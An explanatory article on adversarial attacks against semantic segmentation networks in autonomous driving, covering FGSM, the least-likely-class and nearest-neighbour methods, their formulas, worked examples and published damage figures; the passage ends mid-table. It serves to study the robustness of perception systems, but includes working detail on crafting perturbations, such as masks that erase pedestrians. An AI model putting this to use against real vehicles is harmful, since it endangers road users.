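# Adversarial attacks on semantic segmentation in autonomous driving: the least-likely-class and nearest-neighbour methods

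## What is a segmentation network, and what is an adversarial example against it?

Semantic segmentation is a computer vision task in which a program gives every pixel of an image one class label from a fixed list. For street scenes, the list includes classes such as road, pavement, car, person and sky. The output is the segmentation mask, a map of the image with a label at each pixel instead of a colour. A self-driving car can use this mask to work out where the road runs and what is on it. Camera-based perception also costs less than lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and needs less data, according to Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*.

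An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. Against a segmentation network, it is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but produces a false mask. The least-likely-class method pushes the prediction at each pixel towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which corrupts the whole mask. The nearest-neighbour method removes one class, such as pedestrians, from the mask and fills the gap with the surrounding labels, so the false mask still looks like a street. Both attacks use quantities that a segmentation network already computes.

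### From image to mask

For every pixel i and every class s, the network computes a probability P(s | i, x), where x stands for the image. The probabilities at one pixel add up to 1. The mask takes the most probable class at each position, an operation that mathematicians write as argmax:

$$m_i(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_{s} P(s \mid i, x)$$

For a street photograph of 2048 × 1024 pixels and 19 classes, a segmentation network outputs about 40 million probabilities, one for each class at each pixel. It labels each pixel with the most probable class. A pixel with 0.55 for road, 0.40 for pavement and 0.05 for person is therefore labelled road, as is a pixel with 0.99 for road. The mask doesn't show these probabilities, although a much smaller change to the image will usually change the first pixel's label.

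The network gets its probabilities right, or nearly right, by training on photographs that people have labelled by hand. Training needs a single number for how wrong the output is, the loss. For one pixel the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, the paper behind the nearest-neighbour attack, write the loss of a whole image as the average over its pixels:

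$$J(x, y) = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} J_{\text{cls}}\big(P(\cdot \mid i, x),\, y_i\big)$$

Here I is the set of pixels, |I| their number, y_i the correct label of pixel i, and J_cls the cross-entropy at that pixel. Every pixel has the same weight in this average, so a distant pedestrian covering 500 pixels of a 1024 × 512 image accounts for about a thousandth of the terms.

### The dataset and the networks

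Most attack experiments on driving scenes use Cityscapes, a dataset recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, mainly in Germany (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*). Annotators labelled 5,000 of the images in fine detail, which took more than an hour and a half per image. Of these, 2,975 are for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The test labels are not public, so attack studies generally report results on the validation images. The annotators distinguished 30 classes, but the benchmark excludes those that are too rare and scores the remaining 19.

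Even here, the correct label is slightly uncertain. When different annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels. Cordts and colleagues also didn't record in heavy rain and snow, so Cityscapes results describe performance in fair weather.

The images measure 2048 × 1024 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. Attack experiments often halve the width and height, which leaves 524,288 pixels. Metzen and colleagues did this to save computation. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) did it in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* because some of their networks ran out of memory at full size.

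Five networks come up again and again:

- FCN-8s, from Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, turns an image classifier into a segmentation network by recasting its last layers as convolutions (small filters that slide across the image), and sharpens the coarse result with predictions from two earlier, finer layers.
- PSPNet, from Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network*, pools image features over the whole frame and over grids of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 regions, so that the label of each pixel depends on the scene around it.
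- DeepLab uses dilated convolutions, filters with gaps between their sampling points, and its second version applies several spacings side by side, which, as *Recent progress in semantic image segmentation* (2018) explains, captures objects and their context at multiple scales.
- ICNet, from Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *ICNet for Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on High-Resolution Images*, runs a heavy network on a quarter-size copy of the image and light ones on the larger copies, and reaches 30 frames per second at full resolution.
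- SegFormer, a design from 2021, builds its encoder from transformer layers, in which distant parts of the image can influence one another directly.

Halving the size of the images can make a segmentation network miss pedestrians even without an attack. In an example from the ICNet paper, a distant person and a distant traffic light disappeared from the mask when a version of PSPNet was given half-size images.

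### Scoring a mask

The plain share of correct pixels is a poor score for street scenes, because a network can do well on it with road, buildings and sky alone. The standard score is the mean intersection over union, mIoU. For each class it divides the overlap of the predicted and the true region by the area that the two cover together, and then it averages over the N classes:

$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{s} \frac{TP(s)}{TP(s) + FP(s) + FN(s)}$$

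TP(s) counts the pixels of class s that the network labels correctly. FP(s) counts the pixels it mistakenly labels s, and FN(s) counts the pixels of class s that it misses. On Cityscapes, these counts cover the whole evaluation set except pixels that the annotators marked as unclear.

In a toy image of 100 pixels, 90 show road and 10 show a pedestrian. The network labels all the road pixels and 6 of the pedestrian pixels correctly, but labels the other 4 as road. The intersection over union (IoU) is 6/10 = 0.60 for the pedestrian class and 90/94 = 0.957 for road, so the mean (mIoU) is 0.78. If an attack makes the network label those 6 pedestrian pixels as road too, the pedestrian IoU drops to 0 and the road IoU to 90/100 = 0.90, so the mIoU falls to 0.45. The share of correctly labelled pixels falls only from 96% to 90%.

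To compare attacks on different networks, researchers divide the mIoU under attack by the mIoU on clean images. In the toy image this mIoU ratio is 0.45/0.78, or 0.58. A ratio of 1 means no damage, and a ratio near 0 means that almost none of the mask is correct. Dividing accounts for the networks' different starting scores. On clean Cityscapes validation images, Bär and colleagues measured an mIoU of 67.26% for their copy of ICNet, while Metzen and colleagues measured 64.8% for FCN-8s on halved images.

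With 19 classes, though, the mIoU is a poor measure of the attack that a driver should fear most, one that removes every pedestrian from the mask. The zero for that class lowers the average by at most 1/19, about 5 percentage points, plus a little for the neighbouring classes that absorb the pixels. Cordts and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that IoU favours objects that cover a large part of the image, even though traffic participants are the classes of most interest. An attack that erases one class therefore needs a separate score.

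### The gradient, the budget and the fast gradient sign method

During training, backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if each weight of the network changed a little, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ. This gradient has one number for each colour value in the image, about 6.3 million for a full-size Cityscapes frame. A positive number means that a slight increase in that colour value raises the loss, and a negative number means that a slight decrease does.

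The attacker also wants the change to stay hard to see. The usual way to enforce this is a perturbation budget ε, an upper limit on the maximum norm of the perturbation r:

$$\|r\|_\infty = \max_k |r_k| \le \epsilon$$

The index k runs over all colour values. With ε = 10, a value of 100 can change to anything from 90 to 110. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, and the attacks normally change nearly all of them. Metzen and colleagues describe noise at ε = 10 as perceptible only on closer inspection. Arnab and colleagues tested budgets from 0.25 to 32 and stopped there because the noise had become conspicuous. Some papers scale colour values to the range from 0 to 1, where a budget of 10 grey levels is written as 0.039.

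The simplest way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry of the gradient. Suppose a pixel has the colour values 120, 64 and 252, the gradient at these values is +0.003, −0.00001 and +0.02, and ε is 8. The new values are 128, 56 and 260. The second value changes by as much as the others, even though its gradient is much smaller. The maximum colour value in an 8-bit image is 255, so the attack clips 260 to 255. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes this clipping step.

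Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a change of a few grey levels can do harm because neural networks behave much like linear functions, in which many tiny changes add up. For example, a unit might sum the 1.57 million colour values of a half-size Cityscapes image, each multiplied by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. If an attacker shifts every value by one grey level, up or down to match the sign of its weight, the sum changes by about 1,573. Random shifts of one grey level mostly cancel and typically change the sum by little more than 1. This is why a network can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail on an adversarial perturbation that is no larger.

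For a linear classifier, the FGSM step is the worst possible change within the budget. In the Goodfellow experiments, a budget of a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate of a simple linear model that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%. People could still read the digits easily despite the heavy noise. For a deep network, linearity is only an approximation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) stresses that FGSM is designed for speed rather than to find the smallest perturbation that works.

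The formula contains the correct labels y, which nobody has for a live camera frame. Bär and colleagues point out that the attacker can use the network's own prediction instead, which on a good network is nearly the same as y.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

FGSM in this form is an untargeted attack: it lowers the probability of the right answer and leaves open which wrong answer takes its place. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong answer beforehand. For a segmentation network that answer is a whole target mask t, with one label per pixel. The step changes direction, because the attacker now wants a low loss with respect to t, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the two versions next to each other:

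$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, t)\big)$$

The least-likely-class attack has this form. The literature uses the word "targeted" somewhat inconsistently. Metzen and colleagues call FGSM "a targeted method", yet they explain that it gives no control over which class becomes more probable. FGSM is therefore untargeted by the usual definition, which Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) give in their survey *Adversarial Examples*, and Arnab and colleagues also call it untargeted.

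Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the resulting labels or confidence scores, and may have to compute the perturbation on another network and hope it transfers to the target. In the threat model of Yuan and colleagues, both attackers change only the input to a trained network, not its training data or weights.

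### One perturbation, half a million outputs

A segmentation network predicts a class for every pixel, which amounts to 524,288 predictions for a half-size Cityscapes frame. An attacker has to account for all of them with a single perturbation, whereas an attack on an image classifier only has to change one prediction per image.

Each output depends on a wide patch of the image, called its receptive field, so this can't be split into half a million small, separate problems, one per pixel. For the basic network behind FCN-8s, Long and colleagues give a receptive field 404 pixels wide. A square of that width covers about 31% of a half-size frame, so the receptive fields of neighbouring pixels are almost identical. This width is an upper bound, and Zhao and colleagues, in the PSPNet paper, cite evidence that the area with a practical effect on an output is much smaller. Their own network, however,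 pools over the whole frame, which ties every output to every part of the image.

When several outputs depend on the same input value, a change that raises the loss at one output can lower it at another. The loss is an average over pixels, so its gradient is the average of the gradients of the individual pixel losses. Suppose that raising one colour value by one grey level would raise the loss at one output by 0.5 and lower it at two others by 0.2 each. The sum is +0.1, so FGSM raises the value, even though this makes two of the three outputs more correct. Metzen and colleagues call this competition between target pixels. They suspected that it leaves fewer workable perturbations for segmentation than for classification, and they did not assume that one fixed noise pattern could steer the masks of many different images.

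Cross-entropy makes the competition between pixels worse in a targeted attack. The loss keeps falling as a pixel that already has the attacker's label goes from 80% to 99% confidence, so the attack uses part of its budget on such pixels, sometimes at the expense of pixels that don't yet have the desired label. Metzen and colleagues deal with this by setting a pixel's loss to zero once the network gives the desired label a probability above 0.75, so that only pixels below that threshold determine the gradient.

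## How does the least-likely-class attack compute its perturbation?

The least-likely-class attack began as an attack on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole photograph. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) designed it in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Untargeted attacks only make the correct class less probable, so on ImageNet they can succeed by making the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. This problem hardly arises with ten handwritten digits, because those classes all differ clearly from one another. Kurakin et al. found such mistakes uninteresting and meant the new attack to cause larger ones, such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane.

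Street scenes also contain similar classes, so an untargeted attack on a segmentation network can change a predicted label from road to pavement, or from car to truck. Both changes count as errors, but a vehicle that brakes for the supposed truck still avoids the car.

### The target class and the minus sign

As its target, the attack takes the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image:

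$$y_{LL} = \operatorname{argmin}_{y} P(y \mid x)$$

On a well-trained classifier this class usually has little in common with the correct one. The attacker can read it off the network's own output, so the attack needs no correct label. The simplest version then takes a single step, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, write as:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y_{LL})\big)$$

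This is the targeted form of FGSM, with the least likely class as the target. The minus sign lowers the loss for that wrong label and so raises its probability. A plus sign would make the class even less likely, which would usually leave the prediction unchanged.

Because the least-likely-class attack doesn't use the correct label, it also avoids label leaking, a measurement error that Kurakin and colleagues discovered. They trained a network on FGSM images, a defence called adversarial training, and then attacked it with FGSM. The network classified 86% to 89% of the attacked images correctly, but only 76.6% of the clean ones. They attribute this to the network having learnt to recognise the change FGSM makes to an image, which is simple and depends on the correct label. When they trained and tested with the one-step least-likely-class attack instead, accuracy under attack was 72% to 73%,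 below the 77.3% on clean images. They therefore advise against measuring robustness with attacks that use the correct label.

### Many small steps instead of one

The one-step attack relies on the gradient at the clean image for the whole distance ε. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and a direction that lowers the loss at first may raise it a few grey levels further on. The iterative version therefore takes a small step of size α, computes a new gradient at the changed image, and steps again:

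$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{n+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_n - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_n, y_{LL})\big)\big\}$$

After each step, the Clip function keeps every colour value within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, so each step changes a colour value by one grey level, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. If the gradient at a colour value changes sign between two steps, the later step reverses the earlier one. Some values therefore finish well inside the budget, whereas the one-step attack moves practically every value by the full ε.

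For the number of steps N they used a rule of thumb:

$$N = \min(\epsilon + 4,\; 1.25\,\epsilon)$$

The number of steps, N, has to be large enough for a colour value to change by the full ε at one grey level per step, and small enough to keep the computation manageable. With ε = 16 there are 20 steps, so a value can take two in the wrong direction and still end up 16 levels from where it started. The rule's two terms, 1.25ε and ε + 4, are equal at ε = 16. Below that 1.25ε is smaller, and above it ε + 4 is.

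For some budgets the rule gives a fraction. Kurakin and colleagues state no rounding, Bär and colleagues round down, and Arnab and colleagues round up:

| Budget ε | ε + 4 | 1.25ε | Steps if rounded down | Steps if rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 14 | 12.5 | 12 | 13 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

One step more or less at ε = 10 should make little difference. Rounding matters more for budgets below one grey level, which Arnab and colleagues also tested. At ε = 0.25 the rule gives 0.31 steps, so rounding down would mean no attack. Rounding up gives one step, which Clip then cuts to a quarter of a grey level, making the iterative attack identical to the one-step attack. Arnab and colleagues do report the same scores for both attacks at ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.5.

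A step size of 1 is too coarse at ε = 1 because the first step uses the whole budget, and the second can only leave a colour value where it is or return it to its original. This is probably why two steps did less damage than one to all nine networks that Arnab and colleagues attacked at this budget on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs. The mIoU of one version of DeepLab fell from 66.9% on clean images to 34.6% after one step, but only to 49.0% after two. On Cityscapes, neither one step nor two was consistently more damaging at ε = 1.

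### A worked example with one pixel

Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes an unbounded score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

Suppose one output pixel has logits of 4 for road, 2 for person and −1 for sky. The probabilities are then 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. Sky is the least likely class, so it becomes the target, and the loss for that target is 5.13.

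Suppose also that the three logits depend linearly on 1,000 colour values. The road and person logits have the same weights and differ only by a constant. Each sky weight differs from the corresponding road weight by 0.001 per grey level, and is higher for some colour values and lower for others. Changing one colour value by one grey level therefore moves the sky logit by 0.001 relative to the road logit.

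A single step with ε = 8 raises the colour values for which sky has the larger weight and lowers the rest. Each change adds 8 × 0.001 = 0.008 to sky's logit relative to road's, and the thousand changes add 8 in total. Sky's logit was 5 below road's and is now 3 above it. Sky's probability rises to 0.947, its loss falls to 0.055, and the pixel's label changes from road to sky.

With steps of one grey level, sky gains 1 on road at each step:

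| Steps taken | Sky's logit minus road's | P(road) | P(person) | P(sky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.259 | 0.035 | 0.705 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.947 |

The label changes at the sixth step. The rule gives ten steps for ε = 8, but Clip keeps every value within 8 of its original, so the last two steps change nothing. The iterative attack ends at the same point as the one-step attack because the signs of the gradient never change in a linear example. With ε = 4, the score for sky would end 1 below the score for road, and the label would not change.

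Random noise of the same strength, which shifts each colour value up or down by 8 grey levels, typically moves sky's logit relative to road's by about 0.008 × √1000, or 0.25, which is a twentieth of the gap of 5.

### The ImageNet comparison of 2016

Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For a network with ordinary training, the share of images whose most probable class was the correct one fell as follows:

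| Attack | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-likely-class, one step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Untargeted, iterative | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Least-likely-class, iterative | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

For FGSM they report an error rate of 63% to 69% over budgets from 2 to 32, or an accuracy of 31% to 37%. So as the budget grew, accuracy levelled off at around a quarter to a third under FGSM, the one-step least-likely-class attack and the iterative untargeted attack. Only the iterative least-likely-class attack kept lowering it. In the earlier paper, Kurakin and colleagues raised the budget as far as 128, and FGSM then pushed accuracy down to almost zero, but by that point people couldn't recognise the images either.

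The least-likely-class attack had a smaller advantage at the lowest budget, ε = 2. When an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the five most probable, the iterative untargeted attack did more damage, leaving 43.1% correct against 49.3%. This is probably because slightly raising the probability of a remote class doesn't push the correct class far down the list. From ε = 4 upwards, the least-likely-class attack did more damage on both this top-five score and the stricter one.

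These accuracies count any wrong label as a success for the attack. At 0.7% accuracy, the network got almost every image wrong, but we can't tell from this figure how often it output the least-likely class. The attack also depended heavily on the particular network. Kurakin and colleagues took adversarial images that had fooled one copy of Inception v3 at ε = 16 and gave them to a second copy, trained from different starting weights. Of the iterative least-likely-class images, 13% fooled the second copy, compared with 56% of the FGSM images. They suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of the network used to compute them. The subtlety of these perturbations may also explain why they survived printing and photographing less well than FGSM's.

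### A target for every pixel

A segmentation network outputs a separate set of probabilities at each pixel, so each pixel has a least-likely class of its own:

$$t_i = \operatorname{argmin}_{s} P(s \mid i, x)$$

These classes form the target mask t, which replaces y_LL in the update, and J becomes the loss averaged over all pixels. Arnab and colleagues call this extension natural because segmentation networks already train with an independent cross-entropy loss at every pixel. One backpropagation pass still gives the gradient for all the targets.

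The resulting target mask doesn't look like a street, because the target can change from one pixel to the next. At a road pixel, the smallest of the 19 class probabilities might be 0.00001 for sky and the next smallest 0.00002 for traffic light. At the neighbouring pixel the order might be reversed, which changes the target from sky to traffic light. As Bär and colleagues define it, the attack aims to make each pixel's least probable class on the clean image its most probable class on the adversarial example. A small perturbation will rarely achieve this everywhere, because a change that helps one pixel reach its target can hinder another. The attack can still cause errors where it falls short of this aim, since a pixel is misclassified once any incorrect class becomes more probable than the correct one.

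Averaging over pixels also gives the least-likely-class attack an advantage that it doesn't have on a single output. With cross-entropy, the gradient of a pixel's loss with respect to the chosen label's logit has a magnitude of 1 minus that label's probability. In FGSM, the chosen label is the correct one or the network's own prediction. A road pixel with a probability of 0.99 for road therefore has a gradient magnitude of only 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.55 has 0.45. The uncertain pixel counts for far more in the average, although it would be easy to change anyway. In the least-likely-class attack, the chosen label has a probability near zero, so both pixels have a gradient magnitude close to 1. This difference between the attacks would be hidden with a single output, because the sign function discards the gradient's size, but when the gradients of many pixels are averaged, their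 sizes determine which pixels decide the sign.

An experiment by Arnab and colleagues on Pascal VOC fits this account. They compared FCN-8s with CRF-RNN, which adds a conditional random field to FCN-8s to encourage nearby, similar-looking pixels to take the same label. CRF-RNN gave its predicted classes an average probability of 99.1%, against 95.2% for FCN-8s. It withstood FGSM and the iterative untargeted attack noticeably better, but the two networks barely differed against the least-likely-class attacks, whether single-step or iterative. They argue that a confident prediction has a small loss and so gives an untargeted attack a weak gradient, while the least-likely label has a high loss and gives a strong one. Making CRF-RNN smooth its masks more strongly didn't make it more robust. So the extra robustness appears to have come from the network's confidence, and an attacker could get round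 it by computing the loss for a different label.

The iterative attack has two versions, which differ in when the attacker chooses the target. Kurakin et al. and Bär et al. determine the least-likely class once, on the clean image, and keep it. Arnab et al. describe setting it in each iteration, so the target at a pixel can change during the attack. The two versions are the same for the one-step attack.

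In the worked example, the attack succeeds only if the target stays fixed. After three steps towards sky, sky is as likely as person, and a fourth makes person the least-likely class. An attacker who recomputes the target then tries to raise person's probability. Person and road have the same weights, so person can't gain on road, and the attacker can raise its probability only by lowering sky's. The fifth step therefore undoes the fourth, the sixth repeats the fourth, and the label stays road however many steps follow. If the attacker keeps sky as the target, sky overtakes road at the sixth step.

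Few real pixels will behave like this, because the weights for any two classes differ and with 19 classes the scores can change in more ways. But the example shows that recomputing the target raises whichever class is currently last, while fixing it keeps pushing the same class towards the top. Neither group compared the two versions, so it is unclear how much the choice matters on real street scenes. Their different ways of choosing the target, along with their different rounding, make their iterative results slightly less comparable.

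### What the name covers

The literature also uses the name of the attack for something broader. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, take the "least likely" method to be the iterative update with any target mask the attacker likes, and they remark that the name is misleading. Metzen and colleagues, the same four researchers in a different order, follow this usage and abbreviate it to LLM. Their formula tracks the perturbation ξ instead of the changed image:

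$$\xi_0 = 0, \qquad \xi_{n+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big\{\xi_n - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x + \xi_n,\, t)\big)\big\}$$

Since the changed image is x + ξ, this is the same update, except that Clip here only limits each entry of ξ to the range from −ε to ε and doesn't also keep the colour values between 0 and 255. The step size is again 1, and Fischer and colleagues use the same rule for the number of steps.

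Neither paper, however, uses the least-likely classes as targets in its experiments. For example, both hide pedestrians using the target mask of the nearest-neighbour attack. In a paper on segmentation, "least-likely method" can therefore refer to an attack that corrupts the whole output or to one that leaves most of it unchanged, depending on how the attacker chose the target mask.

Other papers use narrower names. Arnab and colleagues call the one-step attack "FGSM ll" and the iterative one "Iterative FGSM ll", and both names refer only to attacks with least-likely targets. Bär and colleagues call the attack with least-likely targets LLCM and the attack with nearest-neighbour targets DNNM. They compute DNNM the same way as the iterative LLCM, but with a different target mask.

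## How much damage does the least-likely-class attack do on driving scenes?

The iterative least-likely-class attack, at a budget of 8 grey levels, cut the mIoU of six Cityscapes networks from 53–74% to 5–17%. Arnab and colleagues measured this in the first broad evaluation of attacks on segmentation networks. They had full access to the weights and computed a separate perturbation for each image and network. They tested one-step and iterative versions of both FGSM and the least-likely-class attack at eight budgets, doubling from 0.25 to 32 grey levels.

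Two of the six networks, ENet and ICNet, are small and designed for real-time use. FCN-8s and Dilated-Net build on VGG, an image classifier in which each layer feeds only the next. PSPNet builds on ResNet, a classifier with residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Dilated-Net appears twice, with and without its context module, a stack of extra dilated convolutions that uses information from a wider area around each pixel.

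Each pair of numbers below gives the mIoU in per cent after the one-step and the iterative least-likely-class attack:

| Network | Size of weights | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENet | 1.5 MB | 53.4 | 17.0 / 14.6 | 4.3 / 5.1 | 1.4 / 2.7 |
| ICNet | 30.1 MB | 56.5 | 25.1 / 22.4 | 3.4 / 8.9 | 0.8 / 5.5 |
| FCN-8s | 512.5 MB | 62.1 | 32.5 / 24.8 | 14.9 / 7.7 | 3.8 / 4.9 |
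| Dilated-Net without context | 512.4 MB | 59.0 | 24.6 / 20.0 | 8.7 / 5.3 | 1.7 / 4.0 |
| Dilated-Net with context | 512.6 MB | 62.3 | 22.8 / 19.9 | 8.2 / 4.8 | 1.7 / 2.8 |
| PSPNet | 260.2 MB | 74.4 | 51.3 / 36.5 | 16.5 / 16.9 | 1.9 / 8.8 |

Arnab and colleagues found that the noise becomes noticeable on a screen at around ε = 8, so most of the damage happens before a person would notice it. Even at ε = 0.25, the six networks lost between 13% and 28% of their clean mIoU. This matters little in practice, though, because rounding to whole grey levels usually removes such a small perturbation.

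Targeting the least likely class didn't always do more damage than an untargeted attack, which only moves the prediction away from the current class. At ε = 8, the one-step least-likely-class attack left a lower mIoU than untargeted FGSM on five of the six networks. With the iterative versions, each attack was stronger on three networks. On PSPNet the untargeted version was clearly stronger, leaving an mIoU of 8.9% compared with 16.9% for the least-likely-class version.

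### Which networks held up better

On Pascal VOC, Arnab and colleagues compared FCN-8s on a VGG base with FCN-8s on a ResNet base, which are almost equally accurate on clean images (68.7% and 68.8%). After the one-step least-likely-class attack at ε = 8, the VGG version kept 11.4% and the ResNet version 36.8%. The gap was smaller after the iterative attack, when they kept 10.4% and 18.2%. ResNet-based networks did better in general, but Arnab and colleagues leave open why residual connections should help.

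Small networks were often about as robust as large ones. Under the iterative least-likely-class attack at ε = 8, ENet kept 5.1% and the full Dilated-Net 4.8%, although Dilated-Net has 341 times as many parameters. Dilated-Net did better than both small networks, ENet and ICNet, only against the one-step attacks at ε = 4 and above. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that small networks were the most vulnerable, which would be a problem for cars with limited computing power. But those studies varied the number of filters within one design, whereas ENet and ICNet differ from Dilated-Net in many ways and make heavy use of residual connections. The comparison shows that a small network needn't be more fragile, but it can't show that size makes no difference.

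PSPNet had the highest clean mIoU on Pascal VOC, 75.9%, but a version of DeepLab that processes the image at three sizes withstood most attacks better. Under the iterative least-likely-class attack at ε = 8, this version kept 15.5% of its clean mIoU, compared with 11.1% for PSPNet and 11.3% for DeepLab at a single size. Arnab and colleagues attribute this to perturbations losing their effect when the image changes size. A perturbation computed for DeepLab's full-size branch left that branch with 15.5% of its clean mIoU, but the half-size branch kept 96.9%.

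Bär and colleagues cite this finding as a reason for using ICNet in their experiments, since ICNet also processes the image at three sizes. In the Cityscapes table, however, ICNet has the lowest score of the six networks under the one-step attack at ε = 8. Using several input sizes evidently doesn't protect a network by itself, at least when the attacker computes the gradient through all of them.

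### One step against many

On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found the iterative least-likely-class attack far stronger than the one-step version. Arnab and colleagues expected the same for segmentation and found it on Pascal VOC. On Cityscapes, however, the one-step attacks were stronger when the allowed perturbation was large. One-step FGSM at ε = 32 left PSPNet with 2.5% of its clean mIoU on Cityscapes and 27.9% on Pascal VOC.

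The absolute scores for PSPNet at this budget, again in per cent, show where the difference lies:

| Attack | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 74.4 |
| FGSM | 21.2 | 1.9 |
| Untargeted, iterative | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Least-likely-class, one step | 26.6 | 1.9 |
| Least-likely-class, iterative | 5.1 | 8.8 |

The iterative attacks did similar damage on both datasets, but the one-step attacks left less than a tenth as much of the model's performance intact on Cityscapes as on Pascal VOC. An explanation of the difference between the datasets therefore has to account mainly for the unusual strength of a single step on Cityscapes, and less for any weakness of the iterative attack.

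Cityscapes images vary less than those in Pascal VOC, and the Cityscapes labels include shapeless regions such as road and sky as well as objects. Arnab and colleagues suggest that training on such data might give networks weights that a single-step attack can exploit, but they didn't test this.

Bär and colleagues saw the same reversal on ICNet. They ran both versions of the attack on the validation set over a range of budgets, and the one-step attack did more damage than the iterative one. The mIoU ratio fell as the budget grew. Their main example is an iterative attack with ε = 8 and a step size of 1 on one hand-picked Cityscapes image, where a mostly imperceptible perturbation changed the mask dramatically. They mention the dataset explanation but don't pursue it, because they were more interested in attacks that produce realistic masks.

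This looks like an independent confirmation, but the full tables from Arnab and colleagues make it a narrower one. For each budget, one can count the networks out of six on which a single step did more damage than the iterative version of the same attack:

| Budget ε | Least-likely-class | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 32 | 6 | 5 |

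The single-step attack therefore does more damage than the iterative one mainly at large budgets, and this reversal starts at a smaller budget for the least-likely-class attack than for the untargeted one. Up to ε = 4, the iterative attack did more damage in most of the comparisons. The single-step attack had its most consistent advantage on ICNet, the only network that Bär and colleagues tested, where it did more damage at every budget in the table except ε = 2.

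### Later measurements point the other way

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) reports attacks on five newer networks on Cityscapes. PIDNet, DDRNet and DeepLabv3+ are convolutional, while SETR and SegFormer use transformers. Their mIoU on clean images is between 77% and 82%, well above that of most of the networks in the earlier study. The attacks used budgets of 4, 8 and 16, on images of half the original width and height.

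They measured damage with the attack pixel success rate (APSR), the share of pixels that the network labels wrongly under attack:

$$\text{APSR} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \mathbb{1}\big[m_i(x^{\text{adv}}) \neq y_i\big]$$

The bracket counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. A higher APSR or a lower mIoU means more damage. APSR is above zero even without an attack, because no network labels every pixel correctly. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023), the study that preceded this one, measured an APSR of 4.0% to 6.8% for four networks on clean Cityscapes images.

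In the 2024 study, the success rate rose with the budget for every version of FGSM, untargeted or least-likely-class, and the iterative attacks generally outperformed the one-step ones, as they do on ImageNet. The 2023 study found the same on Cityscapes with DeepLabv3+ and HRNet, another convolutional network. It also found that the least-likely-class attacks mislabelled more pixels than their untargeted counterparts.

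For Pascal VOC, Maag and Fischer give exact rates for DeepLabv3+, which mislabels 2.9% of pixels without an attack:

| Attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 17.8% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
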